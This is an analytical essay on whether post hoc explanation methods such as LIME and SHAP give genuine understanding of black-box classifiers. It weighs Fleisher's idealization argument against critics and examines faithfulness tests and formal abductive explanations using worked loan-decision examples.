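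### The charge of rationalization

Several critics think that post hoc explanations of black-box models are no better than the rationalization of a manager who rejects a candidate out of dislike and later cites a gap in the CV. Sullivan quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as writing that such explanations "must be wrong". Rudin wants people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, and argues that for many tasks a model people can follow from the start, such as a small decision tree, is about as accurate as a black box.

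Boris Babic and colleagues made the charge of rationalization explicit in a 2021 article on health care, which Fleisher quotes. They called the apparent advantage of explainability "fool's gold", because the rationale an algorithm produces afterwards need not be the actual reason for the prediction, or even be causally connected to it. People come away with "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the black box better. Babic and Cohen (2023) later described the algorithms as "insincere-by-design". In a favourable review, *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (2025), Price adds that people need to know why a decision was made where procedural justice is at stake, but that in much of medicine they might reasonably trade some understanding for better performance.

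Fleisher reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. An XAI explanation is a model that computes a different function from the black box.

2. This model is also imperfectly faithful to the black box.

3. If an XAI explanation has both of these properties, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that XAI explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding. This conclusion is weaker than what Rudin and Babic claim, because the understanding people get could be real but too limited for their purposes. Fleisher chose the weaker version because it is easier to defend. He accepts the first two premises, which describe the reason for using a simpler model, and rejects the third.

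The reconstruction leaves out Babic's complaint about causes, but that complaint doesn't fit LIME very well. The manager who cites the gap in the CV never checked whether a candidate without the gap would have got the job. LIME does something close to checking, because it changes the input and records what the black box does. If engineers retrained the classifier to ignore "Posting", the word would lose its weight in LIME's explanation. So the explanation depends causally on the classifier, though it can still be wrong about the classifier's reasons.

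### Fleisher's reply

The ideal gas law meets both conditions in the third premise, since it ignores the interactions between molecules and is inaccurate when the gas is dense. Yet students who learn it understand gases better than before. So meeting both conditions doesn't by itself stop a model from providing understanding.

But the premise is only about XAI, so Fleisher also has to show that explanation models resemble the gas law in the right way. He identifies three benefits of idealizations in science and argues that LIME's distortions have all three.

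The first benefit is simplification. A model of an economy that included everything that affects recessions would be as hard to follow as the economy itself. A neural network is similarly hard to follow, but a person can work out one of LIME's weighted sums by hand. Fleisher admits that this proves little on its own, since a simple, false model is easy to write.

The second is flagging, which means giving a factor an obviously false value to show that it is irrelevant. Strevens thinks that setting molecular collisions to zero does this. Fleisher argues that when LIME grays out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, it flags the rest of the picture as making no important difference to the answer "cat".

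The third is focus on one causal pattern, which Fleisher takes from Potochnik and illustrates with vampire bats. The bats have to feed every night, and one that has found nothing may get regurgitated blood from another. Biologists explain the sharing with a repeated game between two players, in which each would gain in a single round by refusing to help but both do better over time if they help each other. Like the Hawk-Dove game, the model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction both affect which traits spread, but biologists leave them out because their effects would make it hard to see how sharing pays off in the long run.

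According to Fleisher, LIME achieves something similar by concentrating on small changes. It may present an applicant's existing loans as unimportant even though they might affect the bank's decision if their number and size were completely different. But the applicant is better off knowing that a slightly higher income would help.

Drawing mainly on Potochnik, Fleisher holds that a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation with information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. Ribeiro and colleagues had in effect tested whether people could use the information in LIME's explanations. They recruited people unfamiliar with this kind of work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The recruits saw ten of LIME's explanations for the classifier of religious messages and marked words it should ignore. The researchers deleted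 those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the exercise twice with new recruits. Each round took a person less than four minutes on average, and the retrained classifiers did better on a separate collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity.

By Fleisher's standard, these people seem to have understood something about the classifier. But they had two advantages over a rejected loan applicant. They saw ten explanations, and they already knew that "Posting" is not a religious word.

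### Aiming at idealization and achieving it

Sullivan objects that Fleisher argues "on the level of ideals". Fleisher shows that LIME is meant to isolate the factors that made a difference, but not that it succeeds. The Dutch nitrogen model's 5-kilometre limit, for example, was deliberate and simplified the calculation, but it skewed the result. Sullivan proposes tests that compare the explanation with the black box itself, to find out whether LIME's distortions are like that limit or like the gas law's.

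Fleisher's paper partly anticipates the objection. He treats the three benefits as evidence that a distortion is an idealization, but he allows that other facts can outweigh this evidence. Like any scientific model, a good explanation model also has to fit the black box's behaviour and make useful predictions. His conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, likewise says that explanation models serve as idealizations "when things go well". He acknowledges that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same decision, that some methods are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and that successful uses may currently be fairly rare. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents explanation models from providing understanding.

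Sullivan's objection doesn't refute that conclusion, but the conclusion is of limited help to someone with a particular explanation. According to the third premise, an unfaithful explanation *probably* fails to provide much understanding, and a handful of successes would not refute that. Fleisher needs to identify a kind of use in which we can expect success. If successes are rare and nobody can predict where they will occur, a doctor who receives a LIME explanation and knows nothing else about it should still doubt it. Fleisher could reply that the methods fail because they are new, not because the explanation model works differently from the black box. This may well be right, but the analogy with science doesn't establish it.

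Mittelstadt and colleagues had earlier compared explanation methods with scientific models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a distinction that the philosopher Mary Hesse made in the 1960s. Some properties of a model are known to match the thing it represents (Hesse called these positive analogies), some are known not to match (negative analogies), and the rest are not known either way (neutral analogies). In the ideal gas law, the way pressure varies with temperature is a positive analogy at low density, and the absence of forces between molecules is a negative one. A weight of zero for "years in current job" in a LIME explanation is usually a neutral analogy, because the applicant can't tell whether it reflects how the network treats job history or is a product of the approximation.

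They complain that researchers in explainable AI generally avoid testing their approximations and working out the domain in which these are valid, but they still consider the approximations very useful to experts who know where they fail.

Fleisher replies in a footnote that these worries about modelling are mistaken, given what Strevens, Elgin and Potochnik have shown about idealization. Their work does not seem to answer this complaint. Fleisher himself lists among the gas law's virtues that physicists understand the limits within which it is accurate. Simplification, flagging and focus don't supply that knowledge, and a method could have all three without anyone knowing where its explanations stop being reliable. Mittelstadt and colleagues seem to be right on this point, and Fleisher could accept it without giving up his argument.

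### What a zero means

Flagging is the weakest part of the analogy. It works in physics because every physicist knows that real molecules collide, and so reads the zero as a signal. An applicant who sees a zero next to "years in current job" has no reason to read it that way. A bank's network could ignore job history, so the applicant will take the zero literally.

The literal reading is sometimes correct, but a zero can also come from the limit on the number of features, as it did for "Host" in the example with K = 1. LIME selects K features for their usefulness to the fit, and the ones it drops may still matter. If 50 words contributed equally to an output and K were 10, the explanation would give zero weight to 40 words that together account for four fifths of the total. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest making K as large as the user can handle, and used 6 in one of their experiments with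 people. This sensibly limits an explanation to what a person can read, but that limit is unrelated to how many features the black box uses.

LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance, because it deletes words at random. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their method as fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that the sampling introduces.

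Explanations of photographs raise a further complication, because a grayed-out patch isn't necessarily irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a Google network gave a picture of a dog with a guitar a 21% chance of being a Labrador. They displayed the patches that counted in favour of "Labrador" and grayed out everything else, so a patch that made no difference looks the same as one that counted strongly against the answer.

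Fleisher considers one difference from physics. The force between molecules can take any value down to zero, so physicists can derive the gas law as a special case of a more complicated theory. Nobody can derive LIME's weighted sum from a neural network in that way. Fleisher replies that Strevens doesn't require such a derivation for flagging, and he gives examples that lack one. This is a fair point about Strevens, but the derivation is also how physicists know that they can safely set the force to zero. Without it, they would need other evidence.

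Flagging and focus are also in tension, because Strevens lets scientists distort only what made no difference, while Potochnik allows more. Fleisher uses both accounts, and each fits some of LIME's zeros. A biologist writing a textbook can tell readers that sexual reproduction matters but is being set aside. LIME assigns the same zero whether a feature made no difference or belongs to another pattern, and the reader of the explanation needs to know which. A loan applicant can forget about years in the job if they made no difference, but if LIME assigned them a zero because only a large change would matter, waiting a few years might get the applicant the loan.

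### Distortions that nobody chose

Idealizations are supposed to be deliberate, and some definitions, including the one in *Explaining with Models* (Jebeile and Kennedy 2015), require it. LIME may not meet this condition, because an optimizer determines which features get a weight of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, had never seen the bank's network, and the loan officer who runs the software may not know that it limits each explanation to K features.

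Requiring that a distortion be deliberate helps distinguish idealizations from mistakes. The philosopher Juan Durán compares typical post hoc explanations with Ptolemy's model of the planets, in which the Earth stands still. Knoks and Raleigh (2022) describe the comparison in their survey of this debate, *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Ptolemy's model accounted for the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, but it didn't give genuine understanding of why they do. Anyone who defends LIME by pointing to the gas law has to explain why LIME isn't more like Ptolemy's model. One natural answer is that astronomers who used Ptolemy's model generally believed that the Earth stood still, so this was a mistake and not an idealization. A defender of LIME can give that answer only if LIME's distortions are deliberate.

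Some explanation methods clearly are idealized models. Ribeiro and colleagues decided to represent every black box as a weighted sum, to describe inputs as lists of ones and zeros, and to cap the number of features. They knew that this would misrepresent most models, and pointed out that no combination of image patches could explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Nobody decided that the word "Host" in particular should get zero weight. But if a designer made a map like that of the London Underground with software that straightens every line, we would probably call the map a deliberate distortion even if the designer had never thought about one particular bend. Choosing the procedure therefore seems to be enough to satisfy the definition.

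Choosing the procedure deliberately may not give anyone a reason to trust the result. Fleisher treats deliberate misrepresentation as evidence that a model is a successful idealization. In physics it often is, because someone who sets a quantity to zero on purpose usually has some idea of its size and has judged that it won't matter. The designer of the map can likewise compare the straightened lines with a survey of the tunnels. LIME's developers made no such judgment about any particular network, so their deliberate choices provide very little evidence about whether a given zero is harmless.

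Knoks and Raleigh trace the difficulty to what modellers know about the target. When we build a simplified model of a physical process or an economy, we choose what to leave out, so we have a reasonable idea of how important it is. With a neural network we have no "independent grip" on the target, because we don't know how it turns inputs into outputs. We therefore can't say how the explanation model simplifies it, or when the features it ignores might become important. Like Fleisher, Knoks and Raleigh see no obstacle in principle, but they think the worry about pseudo-understanding will remain pressing until someone finds a principled way to tell a useful simplification from an oversimplification. They returned to the dispute in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*, published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in October 2025.

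We have more independent knowledge of the systems being explained than their survey suggests. We can observe a network's outputs for as many inputs as we like, even if we may not know how it computes them. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME against a known answer. They trained simple classifiers to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones, with each classifier using at most ten words from any review. Because these classifiers were easy to read, the researchers knew exactly which words mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them.

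This is the right kind of evidence because it compares the explanation with a more accurate description of the target, much as the ideal gas law can be checked against the virial expansion. But the test favoured LIME. The classifiers used at most ten words and LIME could list ten, so it never had to omit a word that mattered. For a large network that draws on hundreds of features, nobody has a list of the features that matter to check the explanation against.

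## Testing whether an explanation keeps what made the difference

When nobody can interpret a network, tests of an explanation have to rely on the network's outputs. Sullivan derives three rules for such tests from minimalist idealization, Strevens's view that a model may distort only what made no difference to the outcome.

### Map, elimination and prob

Let b be the black-box model and e the explanation model, such as LIME's weighted sum. The rule that Sullivan calls map requires both to give the same output for every input x:

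b(x) = e(x) for all x.

Elimination is closer to Strevens's own procedure. Let X be all the features of a case, and I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For every set of features Y taken from I, the rule requires that

b(X − Y) = b(X).

If LIME gives zero weight to an applicant's postcode and years in the job, the network's decision has to stay the same when either or both are removed.

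Prob relaxes either of these rules:

P(rule(x)) > t for all x,

where t is a threshold such as 0.8. Sullivan doesn't specify what the probability ranges over. For map, the natural choice is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the black box agree.

Map does not test which features an explanation names. Suppose a bank's network uses only income, and nearly everyone in certain postcodes has a low income. A decision tree that uses only postcodes could then agree with the network about almost every past applicant while misrepresenting how the network decides. The two would disagree about a rich applicant from a poor postcode. Strictly, map covers every possible input, including that one, but in practice researchers measure agreement on a dataset that may contain few such people. Elimination detects the error directly, because the tree treats income as irrelevant and removing income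 changes the network's decisions.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail map, because they never match the black box perfectly. They do better under prob, depending on the threshold, but she thinks even 0.8 may be too low if the explanation must identify causes. She would accept prob for finding bugs or biases, where a probable reason is a useful lead, but an applicant may want the actual reason for a refusal.

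In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experimental test of elimination, but she argued indirectly that the methods don't reliably satisfy it, since people can manipulate attributions to hide a feature that a model relies on. This shows that failures are possible, but not how common they are when nobody is trying to deceive.

### Where the figure of 85 percent comes from

As evidence about map, Sullivan cites a study by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. They trained a five-layer neural network to predict depression from the records of about 33,000 people, then imitated it with if-then rules. Their method, MUSE, divides people into groups, for example by whether they smoke, and gives separate rules for each group. They compared it with two other ways of learning rules and with LIME, including a version of LIME that uses small sets of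 rules instead of weighted sums. Sullivan reports that the best method only approached 85% agreement with the network, and that LIME often scored lower.

The best method in that comparison was a rule-based surrogate rather than a feature attribution method, and the comparison didn't include SHAP. Agreement depends on how complicated the rules may be, so the figure isn't a ceiling. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that MUSE reached about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. The figure of about 85% appears in an earlier version of the work, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017), where the method reached 85% with five groups of people and LIME reached it with about 20 local models.

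Agreement also varies with the data. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) measured 83% to 88% agreement for MUSE on three tabular datasets, but 72% to 75% for an adapted version on three text datasets. Sullivan's conclusion that these surrogates fail map still holds, because any disagreement is enough to fail it. But the 85% figure is much weaker evidence about how badly LIME and SHAP fail it.

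### Shapley values and two small examples

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. Let the members join one at a time, and credit each with the change in winnings when they join. Then average each member's credit over all possible orders. For a model with m features, the Shapley value of feature i is

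φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a bank's filter outputs 1 to flag a joint loan application if either partner has unpaid debts, and 0 otherwise. In this application, both partners have debts. A missing feature counts as 0, and we add the two partners' debts one at a time. If we add the first partner's debts first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and adding the second partner's debts changes nothing. In the other order, the second partner's debts produce the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each partner's debts 0.5.

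Suppose that another filter flags an application if exactly one of the two partners has signed it (an exclusive-or). Both partners have signed, so the filter doesn't flag the application. The signature that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other brings it back to 0. Each signature gets +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values are 0.

A linear fit gives the same weights. If we fit a weighted sum to the four possible applications and count them all equally, the debts get 0.5 each (with a constant of 0.25) and the signatures get 0 each (with a constant of 0.5). This is what each explanation predicts:

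| Features present | Debts: filter | Debts: Shapley | Debts: linear fit | Signatures: filter | Signatures: Shapley | Signatures: linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the debts, both explanations pass map if we treat any prediction of 0.5 or more as a flag, though the numbers often don't match. They therefore also pass prob at any threshold below 1. They pass elimination trivially, because neither marks any feature as irrelevant, so there is nothing to remove.

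But the applicants still don't learn that either partner's debts would have been enough. Both methods would also give each partner's debts 0.5 if the filter flagged only couples in which *both* partners have debts. Paying off one partner's debts would then remove the flag, whereas under the actual filter the flag would remain. Strevens's procedure would separate the two cases. Under the actual filter, it would keep only one partner's debts, because the flag follows from those alone. Sullivan's formula for elimination leaves out this step, because it checks only the features that an explanation omits, not whether the explanation includes too many.

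For the signatures, both explanations fail the map test. They are right about two of the four applications, so they pass the prob test only if the threshold is below 0.5. They also fail the elimination test, because removing either signature alone makes the filter flag the application. Removing both doesn't change the decision, so a test that removed all the supposedly irrelevant features at once would miss this failure. The elimination test therefore has to try every combination of features, and with 20 features there are more than a million.

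Real LIME would do better here than the equally weighted fit, because it counts copies close to the original more heavily. If an application with one signature counts half as much as the original, and one with none a quarter as much, each signature gets a weight of −1/3. The negative sign is correct, since removing either one would raise the output.

### What it means to remove a feature

When Strevens removes a statement from a derivation, the derivation continues without it. But a trained network needs a number for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another one.

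The choice of replacement can decide the result. Suppose a network refuses loans to anyone with an income below £35,000, and an applicant earns £30,000. If we replace the income with zero, the network still refuses, and income seems irrelevant. If we replace it with an average income of £40,000, the network approves the loan, and income seems decisive. Images have the same problem. Researchers often remove part of a picture by painting it black, which barely changes a photograph of the night sky.

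Another option is to average over many replacement values, which SHAP usually draws from the training data. Suppose all four combinations of features are equally common for both filters. The exclusive-or filter then outputs 0.5 on average. Learning about one signature leaves this average unchanged, and learning about both lowers it to 0, so each signature gets −0.25 instead of 0. The debts get 0.125 each instead of 0.5. The filters, the applications and Shapley's formula are unchanged.

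Setting the forces between gas molecules to zero has a clear meaning, but the right value to substitute for an applicant's income depends on what someone wants to know. The applicant may want to compare their current income with a slightly higher one, while an auditor may ask whether the decision would have been the same at any income.

Replacements can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If the network's output changes, the cause may be the strange combination rather than the loss of information.

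### Why the attribution can't replace the test

Feature attributions can't replace the test if the method that produces them is both complete and linear. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, with such methods, we can't safely infer from a zero attribution that the output doesn't depend on the feature, or from a positive one that raising the feature raises the output. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over some baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution its own function would get alone. Both properties hold for SHAP and for integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

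Suppose an applicant's score depends only on income, and the applicant's score and the average score are both 20. The gap between them is zero, so a complete method has to give income an attribution of zero. It has to do this whether the score rises steeply, falls steeply or stays flat as income increases around this applicant's level.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this. For any behaviour near a case and any attribution, some model has both. It only has to behave suitably far away from the case, where the baseline includes other examples. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. They show that

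specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity and sensitivity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the first and the second hypothesis are true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. It is a worst-case result, because the rule has to work for every model in the class. Attributions might work better on networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied individual features by up to 10% of their range and compared the networks' responses with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better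 on tabular data, as did measuring the slope of the output. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for ten features, roughly 20,000 runs give an over 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the inputs, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a single prediction by a small model, 20,000 runs take little compute, but the approach is infeasible when every pixel of a photograph is a feature.

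### Tests that delete features

Researchers were deleting features to test explanations years before Sullivan wrote. In one common deletion test, which Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues used in 2018, a program removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how fast the probability of the predicted class falls. A steep fall suggests that the explanation found pixels the network relies on. Elimination instead removes the lowest-ranked features.

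Sara Hooker and colleagues worried that networks might react to the damage done by removing pixels, so in 2018 they proposed retraining the network on the altered pictures. In this test, several popular explanation methods selected pixels that mattered no more than random ones. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it produces a different network. If two features carry the same information and one is removed, the new network can use the other, even if the original network never did.

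For text, Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores in 2020. Let r be the words that an explanation selects from a text x, and p the probability that the model gives its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting its words from the input should weaken the model's prediction. It also has a sufficiency score close to zero, because its words alone should preserve the prediction.

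Sufficiency comes close to elimination, because it removes everything the explanation left out. But it tests only one combination, with all those features removed at once. An explanation that leaves out both signatures gets a perfect sufficiency score, because removing both doesn't change the output. Comprehensiveness is unreliable when features are redundant. If an explanation includes only the first partner's debts, deleting them changes nothing and the score is zero, although those debts are enough for the flag. Including both partners' debts gives perfect scores on both measures, even though one partner's debts would be enough.

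Taken strictly, then, these scores don't contradict Sullivan's remark that elimination had no experimental test. Work in formal logic does.

### Features that guarantee the decision

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that entails the model's output. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) connects such explanations to an older concept in logic, the prime implicant. A set of features S is sufficient for the decision b(x) if

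b(x′) = b(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S.

It is minimal if removing any feature from S would break this guarantee. There are two such explanations for the debts, one for each partner, but only one for the signatures, which contains both signatures. This definition therefore gives the right answer in both cases that Shapley values obscure.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, work through an example that closely resembles Strevens's procedure. A simple classifier scores animals on seven classes, using one question per class, and picks the class with the highest score. It labels a bear a mammal because the bear produces milk, which gives "mammal" a score of 0.36. A program first tries to drop the fact that the bear has no feathers. Even a feathered animal would score only 0.29 for "bird", so "mammal"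 still follows and the program drops the fact. Next it tries to drop the milk. The classifier could label an animal with feathers and no milk a bird, so the milk has to stay. Every other feature is unnecessary, which leaves the explanation that the animal produces milk.

The method still differs from Strevens's. The program shortens the description of the bear but keeps the whole classifier as a premise, so it doesn't simplify how the classifier works. It also keeps exact values where Strevens would give a range. For example, a standard abductive explanation would include an income of £30,000, not an income below £35,000. And an abductive explanation contains nothing false, so it is an abstraction rather than an idealization. The method that applies Strevens's test most strictly therefore produces no falsehoods that need justifying.

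Ignatiev and colleagues used the same definition to check other explanations five years before Sullivan's remark. They trained boosted trees, which are large collections of small decision trees, on five datasets, including ones about loans and criminal reoffending. For each case, they took the features that LIME named and used a logic solver to search for an input with the same values for those features but a different prediction. They had chosen how many features LIME would list based on an abductive explanation of the same case, so the list was long enough to contain a sufficient set.

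LIME's features failed to guarantee the prediction in 24% of cases on the loan data and 94% on the reoffending data, with the other three datasets in between. In up to 21% of cases, the features guaranteed the prediction but included some that weren't needed. Anchors, a later method from LIME's developers that gives explanations as rules, failed to guarantee the prediction between 3% and almost 100% of the time. For example, its explanation for why a model classed a pit viper as a reptile was that the animal had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset has none of these either, but the model classed it as an amphibian.

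This standard is stricter than what LIME is designed to do, which is only to match the model near one case. The solver can set the remaining features to any values, including combinations that no real person has. Still, someone who reads the omitted features as irrelevant is relying on the guarantee that LIME's explanations usually lacked. The experiment didn't include SHAP or neural networks.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use abductive explanations in *Explainability is NOT a Game* to argue against Shapley values altogether. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and show that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The two methods conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have a job and no debts, and refuses an applicant who has a job and debts. The debts alone guarantee the refusal,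 so the job is irrelevant by their definition. But if all four combinations of job and debts are equally common, the job gets a Shapley value of +1/8 and the debts get −3/8.

I do not find this particular case damaging, since having a job did count in the applicant's favour.

An explanation that gives a relevant feature a value of exactly zero is harder to defend. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defines this as a separate kind of failure. It also defines a worse one, in which a relevant feature gets zero while an irrelevant feature of the same case gets a non-zero value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading rankings on publicly available classifiers too, so the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

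More recent work also measures surplus features, which Sullivan's formula misses. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) asks language models to explain yes-or-no decisions and compares their answers with a complete list of the minimal sufficient sets. It scores each answer's sufficiency and its number of surplus features separately.

### Guarantees for larger networks

Finding one minimal set takes about one solver call per feature, and for a neural network each call can be very slow. Finding the smallest set is harder still. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this problem is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

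Researchers have made the task more manageable by asking for a weaker guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) requires the decision to stay the same only for inputs within a fixed distance of the original. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does the same for images, letting each pixel change by at most 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. A pixel that is irrelevant within these limits might still affect the decision if it were turned black.

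Their method also speeds up the search by discarding many pixels at once. This is risky because pixels can be like the partners' debts, where either can go but not both. The program therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a whole batch of pixels, and discards the batch only if an effect that large couldn't change the decision. On one network for handwritten digits, the best earlier method took 57 seconds per image and left an average of 160 pixels. Combined with the new method, it took 34 seconds and left 114. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs, and they believe nobody had done this before for a network that complex. All of these networks are tiny compared with the ones behind chatbots.

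An explanation that includes 114 of the image's 784 pixels is also far from simple. Minimalist idealization is supposed to provide both simplicity and the difference-makers, but explanations of these networks are rarely both guaranteed and short enough to take in.

A probabilistic guarantee can make explanations shorter. Bassan and colleagues define a set S as sufficient to degree δ if

P(b(z) = b(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

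where z is an input drawn at random. This amounts to Sullivan's prob applied to a strict form of elimination. Unfortunately, learning more about a case can make its outcome less probable. In the example of the bank that requires a job and no debts, three quarters of all applicants get a refusal, but only half of those with a job do. With δ = 0.7, the empty set passes and the set containing only the job fails. Dropping features one at a time is then no longer a reliable way to find a minimal set, and the problem becomes NP-hard even for decision trees.

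Bassan and colleagues prove that the global version of the problem is easier. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can efficiently find a minimal set of features that preserves a network's decisions on average over all cases. A bank could use this to learn which features its network generally needs. But a rejected applicant wants to understand a single decision, and no comparably efficient method exists for that unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

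## Explanations that hold only near one case, and explanations that disagree

The ideal gas law omits detail so that it can cover nearly all gases, whereas LIME sacrifices general accuracy to describe a single decision. Sullivan suggests that LIME's approach may be a new idealization practice, which she calls "hasty generalization". She leaves open exactly what the practice consists of and what could justify it, but she warns researchers against defending a failed method simply by claiming that it belongs to a new practice.

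Hasty generalization is drawing a broad conclusion from too few cases. LIME's users make this mistake if they apply one person's explanation to everyone else, but nobody can avoid generalizing a little. For example, when a rejected applicant reads that a slightly higher income would help, the explanation is about a different application from the one the bank refused. Anyone who wants to justify local explanations therefore has to show how far from the original case they still hold.

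### A local idealization that works

Physicists have a local idealization of their own in the theory of the pendulum. The force that pulls a pendulum back towards the middle is proportional to the sine of its angle, which makes the exact equation of motion hard to solve. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost the same as θ. If we replace one with the other, the equation has a simple solution, in which a full swing back and forth takes

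T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the pendulum's length and g the strength of gravity. For a one-metre pendulum this is about 2.01 seconds, however far it swings.

The real period does depend on how far it swings. If θ is the largest angle the pendulum reaches, the true period is

T × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …).

At 20 degrees, the terms after the 1 add up to about 0.008, so the true period is 0.8% longer than the simple formula predicts. At 60 degrees, it is 7% longer. Someone timing a swing by hand wouldn't notice an error of 0.8%, but a clock designed with the simple formula would lose about 11 minutes a day if its pendulum swung 20 degrees to each side.

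Like LIME, the pendulum formula replaces a curve with a straight line that is accurate only near one point. But the formula restricts only the size of the swing, and it holds for pendulums of any length, on the Moon as well as on Earth. Physicists can also calculate the error before building the pendulum, because they know how quickly the sine function curves away from the line. Nobody has a comparable formula for how quickly a bank's network departs from LIME's weighted sum.

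In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out what a user would have to know instead. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the known prediction. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out some combination of predictions for other cases. Suppose the explanation is the model's slope at one point. If the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, the slope is uninformative. Knowing that the model is a straight line with tiny wiggles doesn't help, because a wiggle at the applicant's exact position can have any slope. The slope becomes informative once the user knows limits on both how steep the model can be and how quickly its slope can change. Physicists know both limits for the sine function.

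### The choice of neighbourhood

Without such limits, a local explanation can depend heavily on how large a change to the input the method tests. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller, in which someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If they heard that it had three wings, they would still think it was a bee, since it had probably lost one. If they heard that it had two, they might decide it was a fly. The number of wings therefore seems irrelevant if we consider removing one wing but important if we consider removing two.

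A smaller neighbourhood makes the fit more accurate but can also make it useless. Suppose a network refuses everyone with an income below £35,000, and an applicant earns £30,000. If LIME tries only incomes within £1,000 of £30,000, the network refuses every altered copy of the application, and LIME gives income a weight of zero. That weight is perfectly accurate within the neighbourhood, but the applicant needs to know about the £35,000 threshold.

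The exclusive-or filter is simple enough for us to calculate the effect of the neighbourhood exactly. The filter flags a joint application if exactly one partner has signed. Both have signed, so its output is 0, and we saw that a fit that counts all four possible applications equally gives each signature a weight of 0. Now multiply a copy's importance by w for each signature it lacks. Copies with one signature then count w times as much as the original, and the copy with none counts w² times as much. By symmetry, both signatures get the same weight b. The fit chooses b and a constant a to minimize

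(a + 2b)² + 2w(a + b − 1)² + w²a²,

and the solution is

b = (w − 1)/(w + 1), a = 2/(1 + w)².

As the neighbourhood shrinks, w falls from 1 towards 0, and the weight of each signature goes from 0 to −1:

| w | Weight of each signature | Prediction, both signed | Prediction, one signed | Prediction, none signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
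| 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| near 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual output | | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With w near 0, the explanation is exactly right about removing one signature but badly wrong about removing both. With w = 1, it is off by the same amount for all four applications. Each row is the best possible weighted sum for its neighbourhood, so the fitting procedure gives no basis for choosing between them.

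LIME's users set w by choosing the width σ. If D² is the number of missing signatures, then w = e^(−1/σ²). A width of 2 gives each signature a weight of −0.12, and a width of 0.5 gives −0.96. A loan officer who saw only the weight of −0.12 might conclude that signatures hardly affect the filter.

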